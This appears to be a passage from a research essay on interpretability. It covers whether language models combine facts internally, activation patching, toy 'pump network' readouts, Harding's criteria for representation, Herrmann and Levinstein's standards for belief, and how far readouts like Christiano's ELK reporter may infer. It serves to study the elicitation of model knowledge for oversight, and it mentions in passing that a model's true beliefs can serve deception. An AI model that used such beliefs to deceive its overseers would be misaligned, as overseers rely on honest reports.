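Language models often fail to combine facts they have learned, at least when they don't write out their reasoning. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born. They kept only questions for which the model could recall every fact. Three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-fact questions from memory, and at most 12% of those that needed four or more facts. When the prompt supplied the facts, using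 invented names and adding 16 decoy chains of facts, all three models answered every two-fact question correctly.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in newly trained models. The models completed direct statements of a birth year with at least 99% accuracy, but when the answer required two steps, only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%. Most of the others scored close to chance.

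A wrong answer does not prove that the activations lacked the right one, since a model can work something out and fail to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models retrieved the linking fact (here, who directed *Jaws*) but later layers often did not use it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a small model's accuracy on two-step questions rose and then fell during training. The model still recalled both facts, and the failure arose in the second step.

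Sometimes a model does form the intermediate idea. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that Gemma-2-27B does this in puzzles that never mention the link between the two facts. In such cases, an experimenter has a representation to edit, at least for the intermediate step.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues showed that a reading procedure can connect two steps of reasoning that the model fails to connect itself. They found 46 two-step questions whose steps the language model Vicuna 13B could answer separately. One was about the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. They took the activation at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script", which probably represented Microsoft, and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". This gave the right answer to 50% of the questions, compared with 20% when the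 model answered normally and 36% when they told it to think step by step. The comparison favors the procedure, because they counted it as correct if any pair of layers produced the answer.

The model already had both facts, and its own layers produced the CEO's name, but on most of these questions it had not connected the facts until the researchers moved the activation. The rerouted answer therefore shows what the model's knowledge implies, but it does not show that the model had worked this out on the original run.

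### Readouts that use both routes

A readout can use different routes for different inputs. In the second pump network, it might use *c* when the network has stored *c* clearly, and otherwise compute the answer from raw sensor readings that are still present in the activation.

Suppose we swap *c* many times, changing it from 0 to 1 as often as from 1 to 0, and measure how far each swap moves the readout's probability of "yes" towards the copied value. Three very different readouts can have the same average movement.

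| How the readout answers | Effect on individual runs | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uses *c* on half the runs and the sensor readings on the rest | 1 on half the runs, 0 on the others | 0.5 |
| Gives both routes equal weight on every run | 0.5 on every run | 0.5 |
| Answers "yes" if either route does | 1 when *c* changes to 1, 0 when it changes to 0 | 0.5 |

Christiano and colleagues imagined a reporter that stops at whichever of two arguments it finds first, much like the readout in the last row. When the pump is running and the valve is open, either route alone is enough to produce "yes". Removing just one therefore has no effect, which could make that route look irrelevant. In such a case, there may be no good answer to the question of which route determined the output.

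An average is even less informative if the readout uses different information for a particular kind of input. Suppose it uses *c* on 950 ordinary inputs and the sensor readings on 50 unusual ones. Swapping *c* will change 95% of its answers, but none of its answers on the unusual inputs, which may be the ones people most want to ask about.

Looking at individual runs helps, but the edit itself may change which route the readout uses. If the readout falls back on the sensor readings whenever *c* disagrees with them, every swap will trigger the fallback. The readout will then seem never to use *c*, even if it always uses *c* on ordinary inputs.

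*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar and Magliacane, 2025) proposes describing a network with different simple algorithms for different inputs. On two toy tasks, this described a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small more accurately, but there was a trade-off between the number of inputs explained and interchange accuracy. The same approach could work for readouts, but researchers would have to predict the route on new inputs, because sorting old runs by whether the swap succeeded would automatically produce a perfect score.

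### Harding's three criteria

Whether the first pump network represents "*p* and *q*" depends partly on what we mean by "represents". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for when activations represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
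- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A successful probe shows that a representation carries information about a property, but testing whether the network uses that information requires an edit that makes the property harder to read while leaving other properties alone. If the network does use it, its output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, if the edit removes information about whether a subject is singular or plural, a model that was 99% sure of "is" over "are" should become undecided between them. Switching to "was" would not count as evidence of use. Harding defines this test separately for each input, which avoids the problem with averages.

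To test for misrepresentation, researchers instead edit the representation to correct the property. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the representation to encode a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

The first pump network meets the information criterion for "*p* and *q*", since a probe can read the conjunction. But no edit can remove that information and leave *p* and *q* readable, because anyone who can read both bits can tell whether both are 1. We therefore can't properly run the test of use. If we relax the test and change *p*, a light responds, but only because the network uses *p*.

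Harding accepts that real edits will only approximate the ideal, and that when two properties cannot be separated, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. But in the first pump network, each light follows one bit and nothing follows the conjunction, which suggests that the network represents *p* and *q* separately but not "*p* and *q*".

The errors each network can make support the same conclusion. The second network could store *c* = 0 while *p* and *q* are both 1, and correcting *c* would then fix the third light. The first network can misrepresent the conjunction only by misrepresenting *p* or *q*, so it has no separate error to correct.

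Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. They are also relative to a task, so a network might represent the conjunction in one task and not in another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task. Dropping that criterion would not change the conclusion about the first pump network, because evidence of use is already missing there.

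### Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal representation of truth is enough like a belief for the word to be useful. They propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
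- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent and extends to combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses it, as it would a belief, to determine its output.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is a strong enough test alone. In earlier work, the same two philosophers tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Coherence is too weak because "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent as "this is true".

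To illustrate what it means for a model to use a representation, they imagine a model advising someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model might recommend a newspaper instead. Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar because true beliefs help a model both to inform and to deceive, and its outputs will differ depending on which it is trying to do.

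Under the coherence requirement, a method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the sentence that joins them with "and". Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a model might judge the two parts first and combine them in later layers. This would fit Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex.

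But presenting the whole sentence gives the model a chance to combine the parts, so a positive result doesn't show that it had already combined them. A readout could also judge each part separately and apply "and" itself. Its answers would then be coherent even if the model never combined the parts, so their coherence would be evidence about the readout, not the model.

### Whether short inferences count as elicited knowledge

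One reason to count the pump readout's answer as elicited knowledge is that even the direct translator, the reporter Christiano and colleagues hoped to train, has to infer which human description fits the diamond's position. A rule against any inference by the readout or reporter would exclude the direct translator too.

The pump readout's answer also preserves the network's mistakes. If the network wrongly stores *p* = 1, the readout will wrongly answer that both conditions hold, whereas a readout that works from the sensor readings might hide the error. Anyone who wants to know how the network represents the situation therefore has a good reason to treat inference from raw input differently from inference from premises the network uses.

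The main argument against a readout that combines the facts is that its answer can be a poor guide to what the network will do. With Detkov and colleagues' models, such a readout would often attribute to the models an answer they could not produce.

Even a conjunction can require information that the network lacks. If a network gives *p* and *q* a probability of 90% each, the probability of both can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how they are related. A readout that multiplies the two probabilities to get 81% assumes that *p* and *q* are independent. With 100 statements at 99% each, the probability that all are true can be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

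It is also hard to decide which consequences of a network's premises count as things it knows. If they all count, a network that represents the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them. Philosophers call the corresponding problem for human knowledge logical omniscience.

Limiting the length of the inference, an obvious response, could also rule out translation, which can be long too. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics. Working out from that representation how many people are in a room might take a lot of calculation, but the count is exactly what they want a reporter to provide.

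Another possibility is to allow only inferences that the network's later layers could plausibly make. Harding suggests similar limits, such as linearity, on the probes that can stand in for those layers. For the pump, a linear rule would allow "both are true" and "at least one is true" but not "exactly one is true", though this hardly seems to reflect a difference in what the network knows. The rule would also allow "both are true" for the first network, which never draws that conclusion.

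A more promising criterion is where the premises come from. "The pump is running and the valve is open" only combines the network's two bits. "Water is flowing" also assumes that the pipe is intact, and if the readout supplied that assumption, the answer comes partly from the readout. This criterion still doesn't limit how many steps a readout may take, so one could also require the conclusion to help explain the network's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues use a similar standard when they say that a model most likely knows about an event if it correctly predicts the event's observable consequences.

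Interventions can supply some of the facts needed to apply these standards. Swapping *p* and *q* separately shows whether the readout uses both premises. Changing the sensor readings while holding *p* and *q* fixed shows whether it bypasses them. A search for a stored conjunction might find a site whose contents affect the network's behaviour, but an unsuccessful search would not prove that no such site exists.

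Researchers can also intervene on the readout, for example by training it to treat the pipe as blocked and then giving it the same activations as before. If its answer to "Is water flowing?" changes to "no", the readout was supplying the assumption about the pipe. The bare conjunction has no such assumption to change. People who agree on every experimental result could still disagree about whether the network knew that both conditions held, depending on whether they want to learn about the pump or predict what the network will do.
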